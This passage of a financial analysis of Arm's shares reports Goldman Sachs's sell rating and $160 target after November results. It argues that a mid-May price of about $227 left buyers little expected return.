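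Goldman Sachs was more negative, keeping its "sell" rating and $160 price target after the November results. It acknowledged that licence revenue and the next quarter's forecast were better than expected, but thought the clear miss on royalties partly offset this. It expected the shares to stay within a range, with investors watching the supply of AGI CPUs, the phone market and the outlook for royalties.

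A sell rating can also mean that a good company's shares cost too much. May's share price of about $227 already reflected most of Arm's plan. If Arm were on course for its FY2031 target and its shares rose to $240, the price implied by AMD's earnings multiple in March, someone who bought in mid-May would have earned less than 2 percent a year.
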